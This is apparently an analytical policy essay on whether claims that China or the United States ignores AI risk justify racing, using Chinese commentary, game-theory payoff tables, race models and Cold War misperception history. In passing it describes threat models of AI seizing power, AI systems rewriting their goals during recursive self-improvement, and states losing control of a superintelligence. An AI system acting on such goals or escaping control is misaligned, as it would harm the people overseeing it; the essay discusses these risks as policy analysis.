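Liu Shaoshan's account is hard to reconcile with Chen Yixin's, because Chen has less to fear from Mythos if American companies exaggerate what their models can do. If his fear is justified, at least some of what the companies say about danger is true. A company can profit from a true warning, so its motives don't show how dangerous AI is, though they are a reason to be careful about the terms it proposes.

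Some of the critics seem to hold both views. An essay under Xiao Qian's name opens a Tsinghua University collection on AI in China and the United States (2026), and its title calls AI safety a subject for cooperation that the two countries should not neglect.

### What the critics claim about Americans

Liu Shaoshan comes close to making the belief claim about American companies, except that he thinks they profess a fear they don't fully hold. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, goes further and calls the warnings a "packaged narrative" that capital uses to protect its interests.

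Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan University, said that containing China was taking up more of Washington's attention, while "safety, governance and long-term risks are in danger of being pushed aside". Chen Qingrui (2026) presents Xin's comment alongside Trump's and Johnson's remarks from the day before in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*.

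Xin's complaint leads naturally to the argument that a United States truly worried about AI would start by regulating its own companies, though he did not quite say so. That is a fair criticism of politicians who acknowledge the risks and then cite China as a reason to leave the companies alone. It works less well against Amodei, who offered to let independent evaluators into his own company and wanted American labs to slow down.

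Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that American companies would not slow down, the same prediction Sacks makes about China. "No company will actually slow down," Ma told Qi. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." By December, Amodei and Altman had both said that their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman said this had put his company at a real competitive disadvantage. If these accounts are true, Ma was wrong, but they come from the companies themselves.

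A DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, reasoned the same way about his own work. He writes kernels, the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, and he expects AI to match him at it within a year. In a blog post that went viral in September, he wrote that if he slacked off or sabotaged training, other companies' models would advance and end his career anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also wrote that he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the best AI with everyone (translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang 2026).

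These critics complained that the Americans wanted to write the rules without China. Washington could answer this objection about fairness by inviting China to help draft them. None of the critics claimed that Americans would sign an agreement and then break it.

Many of the critics also speak of "the US" as if it had one plan. Qi's experts think that speeding up and slowing down both count as containment. If so, no American decision about speed could disprove the theory, and American policy towards Chinese AI is a better test of it.

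### What gives the suspicion some ground

Amodei did propose to hold China back. He wrote that his measures, if governments and companies carried them out well, would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". He also said that democracies should slow down only as far as they could while keeping their lead. In its policy paper on 2028, Anthropic wrote that engaging China on safety was most likely to succeed if America had already defended its advantage in computing power. Although "strangle" is their own word, the Global Times writers therefore described the order of his plan fairly accurately.

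They were less fair about his reasons. Amodei has said for years that he fears both AI and the Chinese Communist Party, and someone who fears both would want to slow AI down and keep the Party behind. His support for chip controls is strong evidence that he wants America to stay ahead, but it is not evidence that he is pretending to fear AI.

The editorial's three objections also deserve different answers. Chip controls are openly meant to slow China. Distillation is both a commercial and a security dispute. American officials accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba of copying American technology, while Beijing says the practice is common in the industry and accuses Washington of a double standard. Even a developer worried only about safety would protect its model weights from theft, because the thief could as easily be a criminal group as a Chinese lab.

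The charge that Amodei excludes China is partly right. He writes in his essay that global pacing will require China's cooperation, so he does not want to leave China out for good. But he would bring it in only after America had strengthened its position. A government that expects this has a reason to develop AI faster before negotiations start, whatever it thinks of the risks.

### The Hong Kong forum

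By early December, Altman had written an essay and Amodei had published another, which set out five principles for AI legislation. One was a speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research to build better AI systems with little human involvement. Chinese scientists and policy advisers discussed the idea at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by Free Press Journal.

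Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount." According to *Chinese Experts See No Need to Slow AI Development*, on the Russian news site SIA, he added that China should not restrict AI merely because of one concern or another, and that regulators should work on making systems reliable and trustworthy.

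Of all the Chinese statements that autumn, Gao's best supports the American priority claim, since he openly put development first. But he was speaking as an adviser, and he made an important exception for systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, which he would restrict.

That exception covers some of what Amodei fears. An AI system that builds its successor might give it different goals, which is one reason to worry about recursive self-improvement. The panellists reportedly agreed that the industry is already dealing with this. Gao and Amodei disagree mainly about whether to slow all frontier AI development or only the systems that show these abilities.

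Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and chaired the session, cautioned that developers may be unable to predict when a frontier model will exceed its limits. That would complicate Gao's approach, because regulators can't restrict only the dangerous systems unless they identify them in time. Otherwise they have to restrict a wider group as a precaution or wait until a system has exceeded its limits.

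Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with constant innovation. He called AI an engineering system that people build rather than an uncontrollable force of nature. He also urged mandatory incident reporting and said China and the United States should agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents developers must report.

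His reporting rule would supply some of the evidence he wants to rely on. The market is a worse guide, because competition rewards the company that releases first and doesn't make it pay for most of the harm a disaster would do to others. The comparison with aviation is also limited. Investigators make flying safer by learning from each crash, but that method can't prevent a first accident. People who want to slow down worry about a first accident so large that nobody can recover from it.

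Gong had told the Global Times in a July interview that China "isn't seeking competition with any nation" (Lin and Chen, 2026, *From digital to embodied intelligence*). In Hong Kong, he and the other panellists saw room for the two countries to cooperate on safety, and Gao said that conflict would hurt both. They defended continuing AI development by pointing to AI's value and questioning who should set its pace. In their reported remarks, none of the three said that China must continue because America would.

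### Safety rules inside China

American politicians cite China to defeat rules at home, whereas the Chinese critics were mostly attacking foreign proposals. Gao came closest to opposing domestic rules. He sits on a national advisory committee and says that regulators should not curb progress over any single worry, and he may well influence the comprehensive AI law that China is drafting. But he argued that development is important, not that Americans are insincere.

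Chinese regulators kept adding requirements while the newspapers attacked Amodei. In May, three government agencies had told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and officials have begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. On the day Guo condemned fearmongering, China's standards body released a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework.

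Even the Global Times printed arguments for more oversight. In its *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt* (November 2026), experts said that slow regulation was holding back AI adoption, and that oversight should cover a system's whole life, from research to operation. Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, warned that waiting for damage before fixing weaknesses could bring significant losses. Presenting safety rules as good for growth helps their case, because growth is what Beijing wants from AI.

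Suspicion of America could still weaken Chinese safety policy in less visible ways. Companies that want lighter rules can ask for them in private, where outsiders won't hear their reasons. Now that state newspapers have described slowing down as an American scheme, a Chinese official who proposed it would risk seeming to side with America.

The Chinese government has held AI companies back before. In 2023 developers delayed their chatbots for months while the cyberspace regulator finished its rules for generative AI, and released many of the chatbots after the rules took effect that August. But those delays affected product releases, while Amodei wants to limit how fast models improve.

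## When would a rival's indifference be a good reason to race?

Even if critics in Washington or Beijing are right that the other government doesn't care whether AI causes a catastrophe, their own country might still do better to slow down. Whether it would depends on how much racing adds to the danger and how bad it would be to lose, and knowing the rival's attitude isn't enough to answer either question.

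### Two states and three levels of danger

Imagine two states developing very powerful AI. Each must choose between racing and being careful, without knowing what the other will do. Being careful here means keeping the pace and precautions it would choose if it had no rival. A state that races against a careful one wins, and two states that make the same choice tie. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 20, while a tie gives each state 60. A catastrophe leaves both with 0, whoever caused it.

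Each choice is worth its payoff multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe. When both states are careful, the chance of catastrophe is 5%, so each can expect 95% of 60, which is 57. The table shows how the value of each choice depends on how much danger racing adds. The numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning, not to estimate the real odds.

| Danger from racing | Chance of catastrophe if one state races | Chance if both race | If the rival is careful | If the rival races |
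|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 20% | 40% | care 57, racing 80 | care 16, racing 36 |
| High | 50% | 80% | care 57, racing 50 | care 10, racing 12 |
| Extreme | 50% | 90% | care 57, racing 50 | care 10, racing 6 |

With moderate danger, a state does best by racing whatever its rival does, so it doesn't need to know what the rival believes. Yet if both states race, each gets 36, when an agreement could get them 57 each. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each state would be tempted to break the agreement, so the compliance claim matters much more here than the belief claim.

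High danger produces an *assurance game*, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other, and otherwise prefers to race. Racing loses 7 points against a careful rival, because the better chance of winning doesn't make up for the added risk, but it gains 2 against a racing rival. So the decision depends on how likely the rival is to be careful. If that probability is p, care is worth 57p + 10(1 − p) and racing is worth 50p + 12(1 − p). Care is better when p is more than 2/9, or about 22%.

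This is the only one of the three situations in which the claim about the rival can change a state's own choice. A government that sees a 50% chance that the rival will be careful should be careful too, since care is worth 33.5 and racing is worth 31. If an adviser persuades it that the chance is only 10%, care is worth 14.7 and racing is worth 15.8, so it should race. But lowering the estimate from 90% to 30% wouldn't change the choice, because care is still worth more at 30%. Showing that the rival cares less than it claims to is therefore not enough to justify racing.

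If AI is extremely dangerous, a state should be careful even when its rival is certain to race. Racing as well would add so much risk that the state is better off coming second. Someone who thinks AI is this dangerous can accept everything Sacks says about China and still reject his conclusion. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

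In the table's high-danger case, a state facing a racing rival gains only 2 points by racing instead of being careful. Getting the rival to be careful would gain it 47 points if it is careful itself and 38 if it is racing. A government that believes its rival is indifferent therefore has much more to gain from changing the rival's behaviour than from matching it, if it has any realistic way to bring about that change.

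### Would an indifferent rival race?

A government that sees no risk of catastrophe would compare only the prizes. If its opponent is careful, it would get 100 by racing and 60 by being careful. If its opponent races, it would get 60 by racing and 20 by being careful, so it would race either way. The belief claim, if true, is therefore a good reason to expect the rival to race, provided the rival wants the prize.

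A rival that ignores the danger of superintelligence may not want superintelligence much either. It may ignore the danger because it doesn't expect superintelligence to arrive. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks this describes China. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), he argues that if Chinese leaders expected superintelligence, they would hardly be so relaxed about American AI being a year or two ahead. Katzke and Futerman argue more generally in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a state would have no motive to race for superintelligence if it didn't know what superintelligence could do for its armed forces.

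The belief claim therefore supports racing only if the rival believes in the power of advanced AI but not in its danger. Sheehan's account, in which Chinese leaders don't expect human-level AI soon, would support a loose version of the claim but weaken the case for a race.

A rival that does fear catastrophe might race too. If the danger is high, two frightened governments that each think the other has a 10% chance of being careful would both race, and would get 12 each instead of 57. Each would then have evidence that it had been right about the other, even though neither was indifferent.

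### When losing is as bad as a catastrophe

The loser in the example gets 20, on the assumption that coming second is bad but bearable. People who fear Chinese dominance would often choose a lower number. If China could keep America subservient permanently, as Bessent fears, losing might be worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. A Chinese official could say the same about American dominance.

Changing that one number makes racing more attractive at every level of danger. With moderate danger, racing was already the best choice, and its advantage grows. With high danger, a state should be careful only if the chance that its rival is careful exceeds 12/19, or about 63%, up from 22%. A government that thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or to race should now race, since racing is worth 31 and being careful is worth 28.5.

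The change is greatest when the danger is extreme, where care is no longer always the better choice. If the rival races, care is now worth 0 and racing is worth 6, so this is now an assurance game with a threshold of 6/13, or about 46%. Fear of losing can therefore make the rival's intentions matter where they otherwise would not.

Someone who cares less about losing gets the opposite result. If the loser gets 50 and the danger is moderate, racing still beats care when the rival is careful. But when the rival races, care is worth 40 and racing 36. This is a *game of chicken*, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The rival's recklessness becomes a reason for care, just as a driver who is sure that the other won't swerve should swerve.

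People who agree about Beijing's beliefs can therefore still disagree about racing, because they differ on how bad a world where China leads would be. Research into Chinese beliefs can't resolve that. An official may understand the danger of AI well and still accept it. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI.

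### How far competitors cut their precautions

Real developers can also cut their precautions a little at a time. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far they would cut them. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

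A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, as in the example above, where the loser gets 0.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, because the winner's AI works with probability *s* and the team loses *e* if that AI belongs to someone else. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The expected gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ/(*en*) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

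With two teams, complete enmity and µ = 1, each team settles on a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls by half, the chance drops to zero. With complete enmity and five teams, it is 80%. A higher µ makes the race safer, because skill then decides more of the outcome and a team gains less by skimping on safety.

Surprisingly, teams do most damage when they know more. With two teams, complete enmity and µ = 2, the formulas give no chance of disaster if nobody knows anyone's capability. If each team knows its own, the chance is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate. If everyone knows everyone's, it is about 42%, because a leader with a rival close behind takes risks to stay in front. (At low levels of enmity, it can be safer for all teams to know everything than for each to know only about itself.)

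The two governments could still share some information. The dangerous knowledge in the model is about capability. Bessent said the two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models, and these need not reveal how close either side is to a breakthrough. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that agreements require.

When every team knows every capability, the leader can choose a safety level as high as its lead, Δ, divided by the enmity between the teams, *e*, without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the second team must choose a level at least Δ lower, so its AI works with a probability of at most *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), which is at least as good as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. A lead of 0.3 therefore allows a safety level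 of 0.3 if the two teams regard each other's success as a disaster, and 0.6 if they mind half as much, which is the same gain in safety as doubling the lead.

All the teams in this model care whether disaster happens. They assign disaster a value of 0 and know exactly how much risk they are taking, but they still cut precautions. A team with no competitors would choose complete safety, so all the missing precautions count as a *safety shortfall*, the gap between the precautions an actor takes and those it would take without a rival to point to. Skimping on safety at an American or Chinese lab is therefore poor evidence that its managers don't believe in the danger.

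The model can't represent a truly indifferent rival, however, because every team has the same values. It also assumes that safety always slows a team down. A reader in a LessWrong discussion, *ai arms race*, objected that developers need their systems to be safe in at least some respects to work in the real world. This is true of ordinary reliability, because an army wouldn't want a system that ignores its orders. The objection is less reassuring about rare disasters, since a system could work well for years before causing one.

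### Would even the winner regret racing?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is in nobody's interest, not even the likely winner's. They first grant, for the sake of argument, their opponents' view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. They then change these payoffs in three steps.

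They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because a race would make several catastrophes more likely. An AI with the wrong goals might seize power, or a person in control of an obedient AI might misuse it. A country that feared permanent defeat might start a war to prevent it. Societies could also break down under repeated disruptions, or gradually hand control to machines because everyone who refused would fall behind. Solving technical alignment would directly remove only the first of these dangers. Addressing the others requires laws, treaties and new institutions, which take time to build however fast the technology moves.

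A race would also make safety research less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, drawing on work by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, point out that much of this research is about finding out when a system has become too dangerous. That knowledge is of little use to a developer who can't stop without falling behind. And if racing doubles the pace of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it.

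Defenders of racing can reasonably reply that researchers may need advanced systems to learn how to control them, both as objects of study and as assistants. If so, progress in AI would also speed up safety research, and a slowdown would gain less than it seems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could be true of technical work, but a more capable model can't bring about a treaty between two governments that don't trust each other.

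Their next change lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because coming first may not bring dominance if a country needs to be many steps ahead. Keeping such a lead would be hard, because rival governments can steal a company's models and might sabotage or bomb its data centres if they expected to be dominated. An *intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could create a large lead, but it would also make the leading country more likely to lose control of its own system and so fail to dominate anyone.

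The final change raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation would bring its own benefits, such as joint safety research and ways to check what the other side is doing. This creates an assurance game, in which both sides do best when both hold back.

Their conclusion depends heavily on that last change. Without it, racing is never the worse choice. Racing and restraint both score 3 if the rival holds back, and racing scores 1 to restraint's 0 if the rival races. So the case against racing holds only if cooperation works, which is what someone who makes the compliance claim denies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's answer is to use verification to detect cheating and penalties such as sanctions to deter it. They admit that there are few concrete proposals for penalties strong enough.

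Even in their final version, the best reply to a racing rival is to race. They decline to say what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless, because they think nobody can be certain of that. They mention that human extinction may be far worse than a rival's dominance. If it is, care could be the best reply even to a racing rival, as in the example with extreme danger.

Their better reply is that a country's own behaviour affects its rival's. In the moderate-danger example, racing looked best in every case. But suppose the rival is certain to race if we do, which leaves us with 36, and might be careful if we are. Care is then the better choice if the chance that the rival follows is above about 49%. The response claim therefore deserves separate attention, because a rival with no fear of AI might match American restraint to save money or avoid a confrontation, while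 a frightened one might not dare to. The careful country risks losing ground while it waits to find out, and how much that matters depends on the size of its lead.

Threats might also restrain an indifferent rival. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a system of deterrence in which each state threatens to sabotage any attempt by another to build superintelligence. This can work even if the rival doesn't fear AI, as long as it believes that others fear AI enough to attack its data centres. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that a mistaken belief about what is happening inside a data centre could lead to a missile strike, and they remain undecided about the idea. They prefer cooperation, which is less likely to end in war.

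### A race that defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence count against racing. Supporters assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and understand this. The advantage would be decisive only if the technology arrived suddenly, before others could catch up, and could defeat nuclear deterrence.

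If all that is true, a rival should see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its survival and might attack before the project is finished. It could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. America would avoid this danger if the rival didn't grasp what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if the rival thought it could win the race itself. The first condition contradicts the reason for racing, the second is very unlikely for a project of this size, and the third means that America could lose.

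Success would bring its own dangers. A system that can defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the country that built it, if that country lost control. In theory, the country is most likely to lose control during the same sudden leap in ability that would make its advantage decisive. If America kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have enormous power over other Americans, which could end the democracy the project was meant to protect.

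Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed and rational states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. They therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, also known as an assurance game, and recommend ways to verify that nobody is building superintelligence.

Someone who makes the belief claim can reply that the rival isn't informed about the risk. Beijing might fully understand the military value of superintelligence but think that losing control of it is science fiction. China would then race no matter how careful America was, and America would be the only player that wanted mutual restraint. This is the strongest use of the claim that China ignores AI risk, because Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on the rival being informed.

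Yet it addresses only part of their case. A Chinese government with no fear of losing control of AI would still fear American dominance, so it would have a reason to attack. The danger to American democracy would also remain, since it doesn't depend on what anyone in Beijing thinks. Beliefs can also change, and if Chinese leaders are badly informed about the risk of losing control, informing them would take far fewer resources than a race.

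Verification is a more practical weak point. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to have little connection to the rest of the economy, and they expect inspectors to be able to tell it apart from civilian AI. But the companies closest to building such systems also sell AI to the public, and they use similar chips for both. If superintelligence grows out of ordinary commercial models, inspectors would have to judge what a company is doing with its computers, which is much harder than counting them.

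Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a different argument for racing that takes the danger seriously. He wrote in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let America slow down at the critical moment and use part of its advantage to work on alignment. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports him to some extent, since a leader with a larger lead can be safer. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes China wouldn't attack before America got that far, and also assumes Washington would choose to use the lead for safety.

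The last objection is especially awkward for politicians who use this argument. A lead makes AI safer only if the leader is willing to give some of it up. Johnson rejected a moratorium because America would lose its edge. But if America would never give up some of its edge to avoid a danger, the edge can't make it safer in the way Aschenbrenner describes. Anthropic's policy is closer to his reasoning, because it says the company might pause if it had a significant lead.

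### Precautions cost less than delay

A good argument against slowing down may not justify skipping precautions, because a country can develop AI as fast as possible and still test its models, guard them against theft and pay for safety research.

Alexander tried to estimate the difference by looking at the main American safety bills of 2025, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They would require large developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help with mass-casualty attacks, and tell the government about any that could. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year, and that a large company might pay $25 million for the same work. He expected training OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so testing would add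 about a thousandth to that cost.

People who worked at AI labs told him that complexity, staffing and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a figure ten times higher, which gave him his estimate of 1% of the cost of a training run. He allowed perhaps another 1% for future rules, such as outside audits and devices that report chips' locations. If America could train a model ten times as large as China's best without the rules, it could still train one about 9.8 times as large with them.

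The estimate is rough. He guessed the nonprofits' budgets and the cost of GPT-6, and based the final figure on the opinions of lab employees he doesn't name. If a training run cost $2.5 billion instead of $25 billion, the same tests and paperwork would take up about 10% of that cost instead of about 1%. A rule that covered smaller developers would therefore burden them more, although the bills he considered apply to the biggest companies.

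Delay is also hard to measure in money. A company that must wait a month for test results loses a month however rich it is, and in a close race that could matter more than 1% of its budget. Alexander accepts that his estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten and that there could be ten such rules, which together would double the cost of training and cut a tenfold advantage to fivefold. But he points out that selling advanced chips to China could reduce America's advantage much further, to about twofold. Anyone who opposes testing because of the race should therefore object far more strongly to the chip sales.

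His figure also leaves out the cost of acting on a bad result. A test is cheap if the model passes, but if it fails, the company may have to retrain the model, keep it off the market or stop work on the next one. Any of these would slow the company down and put it at the competitive disadvantage that Altman described. A government that requires tests but will never accept a delay would get little safety from them.

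Some precautions could even help a country compete. Alexander mentions that stronger security keeps Chinese spies away from American models, and that tracking chips would make them harder to smuggle. Precautions could also prevent a small accident that might lead a frightened government to impose much stricter rules than the ones he considers. He distinguishes these precautions from laws such as Colorado's, which requires yearly assessments from schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions. Such laws might discourage people from using AI, and he does not express their cost as a share of training costs.

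The worked example shows what his estimate implies. Suppose both states race under moderate danger, so each faces a 40% chance of catastrophe and can expect 36. A precaution that reduces one state's prize by 1% is worth taking if it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 39.4%. Under high danger, where the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both race, lowering it to 79.8% is enough. So a state that has decided to race should still take precautions that reduce its prize only slightly, and it should be more willing to take them the more dangerous the race is. The rival's indifference doesn't change this calculation unless the race is so close that giving up 1% would decide who wins.

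A careless rival is a reason to spend more on some kinds of safety work. Rendall and colleagues argue that no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to give away what it learns about alignment. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. A rival that won't pay for safety research might still use the results if they are free.

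But safer technology can also make racing more tempting. If shared research reduced the danger in the example from high to moderate, two careful states that expected 57 might both start to race and then expect 36. Two states that were already racing would go from 12 to 36. The more convinced a government is that its rival will race whatever happens, the stronger its reason to help that rival race safely.

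## Why might such claims be exaggerated, and were earlier ones true?

A government deciding whether to race has to estimate how careful its rival will be. Much of what it hears comes from people with an interest in the answer, such as companies that want fewer rules and armed forces that want bigger budgets. Some of them exaggerate on purpose, and others are mistaken. Americans made similar claims about rivals during the Cold War and in the climate negotiations of the 1990s, and historians now know enough to check them.

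### Exaggerating on purpose

A company facing a new safety rule gains if lawmakers believe a careless rival is about to overtake it. The same belief helps an agency that wants more money, and a country can use it in negotiations to demand that the other side carry more of the burden. All of them can exaggerate without inventing anything, by quoting only the rival's most reckless general.

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who reports to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. In the model, the sender gives only a rough range for the truth, but can convey more when the two want similar things.

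An example with invented numbers shows why. An adviser knows how indifferent the rival is, on a scale from 0 (as worried as we are) to 1 (not worried at all), and every value is equally likely. The government wants its own haste, on the same scale, to equal the rival's indifference. The adviser owns shares in an AI company and would like the haste to be 0.1 higher. If the government believed his exact figures, he would add 0.1 to each. Once it learned to subtract 0.1, he would add 0.2, and so on.

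Only a vague report escapes this problem. The adviser can honestly say "low" if the figure is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. The government then picks the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the true figure is exactly 0.3, he wants 0.4, which is halfway between those choices, so he doesn't care which word he uses. For any other figure, he prefers the result of reporting honestly. If he wanted the haste to be at least 0.25 above the true figure, nothing he said would be useful, and the government would choose 0.5 regardless.

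So when this adviser calls the rival's indifference "high", the true figure could be 0.35 or 0.95. A government that knows about his shares isn't fooled, but it doesn't learn much either. Voters who don't know about the shares may think he means 0.95.

A rival's assurances about itself have the same weakness. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, a sender can reveal everything if both sides want the same outcome, and nothing useful if their interests are completely opposed. Two governments that compete but both want to avoid a catastrophe are somewhere in between. But even in the assurance game, a government that intends to race does better if its rival is careful, so it will promise restraint as readily as a government that means it.

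Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* studies governments that misstate their own strength or willingness to fight. Suppose two states are arguing over $100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each $20. Each can expect $30 from fighting, so both would be better off with any split between $31 and $69. They may still fight, because each can get a larger share by sounding tougher than it is, so neither believes the other. In Fearon's model, an announcement that costs nothing doesn't change what the other side demands.

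This can lead people to ignore a true warning. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and German leaders took little notice.

Fearon describes how governments misrepresent themselves, not their rivals, but his reasoning also bears on claims about rivals. A government that wants the other side to back down has a reason to hide its own fear of AI and appear ready to race, so if it says little about the danger, that is weak evidence that it sees none.

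### Honest mistakes about a rival

Military planners often prepare for the worst case, and they can do so without believing it. James Schlesinger, US defence secretary from 1973 to 1975, told John Hines, a former US Army officer and defence analyst, that he wasn't sure whether Soviet leaders believed their own "pep talk" about winning a nuclear war, but that he still thought it wise to impress the danger on them. The end of the Cold War let Hines interview officials from both sides and compare what each had thought of the other (*Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, 1995). Schlesinger's caution was reasonable, since a reminder does little harm if the rival is already afraid. But it is a mistake to repeat a planner's worst case as a description of what the rival thinks.

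The political scientist Robert Jervis described another kind of mistake in the 1970s. Leaders who know their own intentions are peaceful tend to assume that their rival knows it too, so when the rival builds weapons out of fear, they see aggression and build more weapons of their own. Jervis also observed that people see their rivals as more united and better organized than they really are.

Soviet generals made a mistake of this kind about American missiles. Soviet tests in the 1960s showed that an explosion at ground level could disable a missile in its underground silo from up to a kilometre away, and the generals assumed that American scientists had found the same. Satellite photographs then showed that American silos had thin covers and stood close together. The generals concluded that the Americans did not expect these missiles to survive an attack and so must be planning to fire first.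 But the Americans measured damage differently, and Hines thinks each side assumed the other measured it the same way it did.

Americans made the reverse mistake. Soviet engineers cut the time needed to launch missiles mainly so that they could be launched before an American attack destroyed them, but many American analysts thought that Moscow wanted to strike first.

Bureaucracies can make such errors worse. Hines recalls that in the 1980s analysts tended to adapt their judgments, usually without noticing, to what they thought their superiors expected. He also exaggerated how well the Soviet army was preparing to fight without nuclear weapons, to counter the belief of many colleagues that it would use them almost casually. Some officials took him to mean that Moscow was about to start a conventional war, which he didn't believe. He noticed the misunderstanding only when he saw people who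 described Soviet leaders as warmongers using his arguments.

### Telling lies from mistakes

The best evidence of deliberate exaggeration is a difference between what people say in public and in private. An official who tells voters that a rival state is indifferent to AI risk, but writes in classified memos that it is frightened, is misleading the voters. If he also calls the rival indifferent in the memos, he probably believes it.

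If a claim never changes even when the evidence does, it probably doesn't rest on evidence, but the speaker may still be sincere. Hines worked with analysts who dismissed signs of Soviet moderation as propaganda, and they seem to have believed what they wrote. A claim that changes with the speaker's needs is more suspicious. A company might call its foreign rivals unstoppable when Congress is considering a safety rule, then say they are years behind when it wants to sell shares.

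The claim is also more credible when the people making it act on it against their own interests. Someone who really believes that a reckless rival is close behind should support measures against that rival even if they hurt his own business. A chip company that cites China as a reason to oppose safety rules, but also lobbies to sell its best chips there, gives listeners a reason to doubt its argument against the rules.

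But a motive doesn't make a claim false. A tank manufacturer who says the enemy has better tanks may be right, and his interest is only a reason to look for other evidence. Abiri's point that the race argument suits companies and politicians may explain why people repeat it, but it has no bearing on whether Beijing fears AI. People who want a treaty have their own motive to make the rival look more worried than it is.

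### How far should a statement move a reader?

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival government is worried about AI, and the government then issues a statement of concern. A worried government would issue one 90% of the time, and an unworried government would still do so 60% of the time because the statement is easy to make and creates a good impression. Out of 200 such governments, half of them worried, 90 worried and 60 unworried governments would issue the statement. The chance that this one is worried is therefore 90 out of 150, or 60%.

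Now suppose the government does something expensive, such as keeping a profitable model off the market because it failed a test for dangerous abilities. Perhaps 40 of the 100 worried governments would do this, and only 5 of the unworried ones. The estimated chance that the government is worried should then rise to 40 out of 45, or about 89%. These numbers are invented too, but we can also use them to interpret a government's inaction.

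| What the reader sees | Probability if worried | Probability if unworried | New estimate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement of concern | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% |
| No statement | 0.1 | 0.4 | 20% |
| A costly act | 0.4 | 0.05 | 89% |
| No costly act | 0.6 | 0.95 | 39% |

Silence lowers the estimate by 30 points, while the statement raises it by only 10. Silence would be surprising from a worried government, because almost all of them would say something. A lack of sacrifices is weaker evidence, because most worried governments wouldn't make any either, so it doesn't show that a rival sees no danger.

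Ten speeches that officials copied from the same policy document are hardly better evidence than one. If the ten were independent evidence, they would raise the estimate from 50% to about 98%.

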